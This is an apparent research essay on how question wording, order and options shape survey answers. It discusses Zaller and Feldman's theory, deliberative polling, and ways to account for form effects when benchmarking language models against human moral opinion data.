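Zaller and Feldman (1992) argue in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* that most people have a mix of considerations, meaning reasons for favouring one side or the other, rather than a ready-made attitude to report. In their account, these considerations conflict on most issues. A question brings some of them to mind, especially any the person has thought about recently, and the person answers by averaging them. Norbert Schwarz has developed a similar account in psychology, as have Roger Tourangeau, Lance Rips and Kenneth Rasinski.

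A simple version of this idea shows why form would affect some people more than others. Suppose that a share s of a person's considerations favour a yes, and that the person answers from the first one that comes to mind. If an earlier question makes each favourable consideration k times as likely to come up, the chance of a yes becomes

$$\frac{ks}{ks+1-s}$$

With k = 2, the chance of saying yes rises from 50% to 67% for someone who is evenly divided, and from 80% to 89% for someone with 80% favourable considerations. It stays at 100% for someone with no opposing considerations.

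Zaller and Feldman tested their theory with a 1987 survey in which Americans answered questions twice, a month apart, about job guarantees, government services and aid to black Americans. Right after answering, half of the respondents said what had gone through their minds. Among those whose remarks all pointed the same way, 87% to 96% gave the same answer both times, depending on the issue. Among those whose remarks were evenly balanced, 50% to 59% did, which is close to chance, although there were only 7 to 11 such people per issue. One teacher wanted more government spending in May, citing a crisis in education, then wanted cuts in June, saying government was too big.

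They also cite an experiment by Tourangeau and others in which question order moved answers by an average of 19 points among people who had mixed feelings about an issue and considered it important. Order had no effect on anyone else.

If Zaller and Feldman are right, no distribution of answers is independent of how the question is asked. People have considerations about an issue before the interview, but they can only turn them into an answer once something has brought some of them to mind, and there is no neutral way to do that.

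The evidence on mixed feelings is less decisive than it looks, because the traditional view predicts much the same thing. Someone with a stable attitude near the middle needs only a small push to switch from yes to no. The theory may also fit moral questions poorly. In the experiment by Tourangeau and others, the effect on answers about abortion was only 4 points, even among the people most easily swayed. Zaller and Feldman expect steadier answers on issues that people often think about, and cite research on moral issues as support. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller later wrote that the core of his model was sound but that he had understated the force of opinions that political leaders can't easily shape. Convictions about euthanasia could well be among those opinions.

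Each view may be right about different people and different acts. Almost everyone in Switzerland condemns bribery, and splitting the list barely changed how people rated bribery. People disagree about euthanasia, and many are probably torn about it themselves, so there may be no precise Swiss opinion of it unless a questionnaire is specified.

### Opinion after discussion

The target could also be what people think after considering an issue carefully, rather than their first reactions. Deliberative polling, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, is one way to measure this. Organisers survey a random sample, give participants balanced briefing material, have them discuss the issue in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. The answers to the second survey would be the target.

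Using considered judgments as the target makes most sense when developers want to decide how a model should advise people, since these judgments seem a better guide than ten-second ones. It makes less sense for testing whether a model describes the public accurately. Few people have been through a deliberative process, so a model that matched the public's considered opinions could be wrong about what people currently think.

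In Ireland, a Citizens' Assembly of 99 people discussed abortion in 2017, and 64% of the votes favoured making it lawful without restriction as to reason. A year later, 66% of voters in a referendum chose to remove the near-total ban from the constitution. The assembly may have anticipated what the wider public would decide after a long campaign, but the two questions were different. Even with a perfectly random sample of 99 people, the standard error would be almost 5 percentage points.

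There is little evidence that reflection makes answers depend less on how a question is asked. Zaller and Feldman expected extra thought to make answers more reliable, so they had half of their sample discuss each part of the question before answering it. Among politically aware people, this doubled the strength of the link between their general ideology and their answers. But it didn't make the answers more stable. Among the most aware, the correlation between answers in the two interviews, averaged over the three issues, was 0.66 with the extra thought and 0.67 without it. Among the least aware, it was 0.47 with the extra thought and 0.68 without it.

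That comparison is imperfect because only the people who answered straight away had the option to say they had no interest in the issue, which removed many weak opinions from their half. Still, the 15 seconds of enforced reflection in the trolley experiments didn't reduce order effects either. Both tests involved far less deliberation than a weekend of discussion with experts.

Even after deliberation, participants answer a questionnaire with a particular wording, order and set of options, and the briefing material could also sway their answers. Organisers could measure part of this influence by giving random halves of the participants different versions of the final questionnaire. If the form distance were much smaller than before the discussion, that would be a good reason to prefer the later answers as a target.

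### Building form into a benchmark

If people form their answers as they respond to a survey, the model should get the same questionnaire that they did. Some benchmarks change the questionnaire instead. For example, *Exploring Large Language Models on Cross-Cultural Values in Connection with Training Methodology* (2024) replaces the ten-point scale for the death penalty with three options, "never justifiable", "neutral" and "justifiable".

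Reproducing a list of survey questions takes little compute. When Kreutner and colleagues put 16 questions to Llama 3.3 70B, each simulated person took 4,288 tokens of input with separate prompts, 8,216 with the questions in sequence, and 723 with the whole list in one prompt. Reproducing an entire interview is harder. The question on abortion is numbered 184th in wave 7 of the World Values Survey, so a faithful version would ask 183 others first. Libovický's single conversation is a step in this direction, although he left out questions on income, health and personal experience and made others less personal.

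The model also needs answers to the earlier questions. If it produces its own, any errors can affect its later answers. If the researcher supplies a real respondent's answers, the task becomes predicting the rest of that person's questionnaire. Even reproducing one form perfectly doesn't show how much the match between the model's answers and the human ones depends on that form.

Asking for a forecast avoids the problem of earlier answers. The researcher describes the survey, the exact wording, the options and the preceding questions, and the model estimates the percentage of people who chose each option. This is probably the cheapest design because it takes one request per question and works with existing data. However, it measures only how well the model predicts people's answers. A model could correctly forecast that 40% of a population condemn divorce and still tell every user that divorce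 is fine. The models that Suh and colleagues trained already make such forecasts for groups of Americans, but not for two forms of the same question.

Averaging over several forms follows from the traditional view, but it can be done within each person or across people. If each person answers several forms, averaging their answers cancels some of the random error and narrows the distribution. However, the longer interviews cost more, and people may remember their first answers. If each form goes to different people, pooling the answers doesn't narrow the distribution, because every answer still contains its own error.

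Pooling the forms barely reduces precision. With 1,000 people and evenly divided opinion, the standard error of the overall percentage is about 1.6 points, whether everyone gets the same form or each half gets a different one. A target that mixes two forms equally is half the form distance from each of them, which is 0.054 for the Swiss euthanasia question. But the mixture depends on which forms the researcher included, and it doesn't show how much the answers differed between them.

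Reporting the mismatch separately for each form keeps that information. For a model that always rates euthanasia 8, the result would be a range from 0.26 to 0.32. This requires no data beyond the split-ballot results. However, researchers might mistake any answer inside the human range for a correct one. On the married woman's abortion, the two German results are so far apart that a model could fall between them by chance. A model would fall within the range most easily on the questions where people are most easily swayed. The range would also be too narrow if some untested wording moved the answers further.

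Both averaging and reporting a range need randomised human data, which exist for only a small share of the questions in benchmarks. Fielding a new split ballot would supply them, at a price. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ between two halves at the usual 5% significance level, each half needs about

$$n=2p(1-p)\left(\frac{2.8}{\delta}\right)^2$$

people, where p is the share who say yes. For a 5-point shift on an evenly divided question, that is about 1,570 people in each half, or over 3,100 per country. A national sample of 1,000 would reliably detect only shifts of about 9 points. Varying many questions in the same survey spreads the cost, and unpublished results have the further advantage that no model can have memorised them. They can go out of date, though, as the shrinking gap between Gallup's two euthanasia wordings shows.

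Cai and colleagues came close to this design in 2026, when they randomised the order of two housing questions for both people and models. Recent benchmarks on moral questions, including the one by Wedgwood and colleagues, instead score models against existing survey results.

Researchers with a 101-question benchmark could run a split ballot on 20 randomly chosen questions instead of all of them, fielding two forms of each and reporting the model's mismatch with both. Because the questions wouldn't be chosen for their known sensitivity, the average distance between forms would be a fair estimate for the whole benchmark, but only for the changes tested. Researchers would learn little from it about any one of the other 81 questions.
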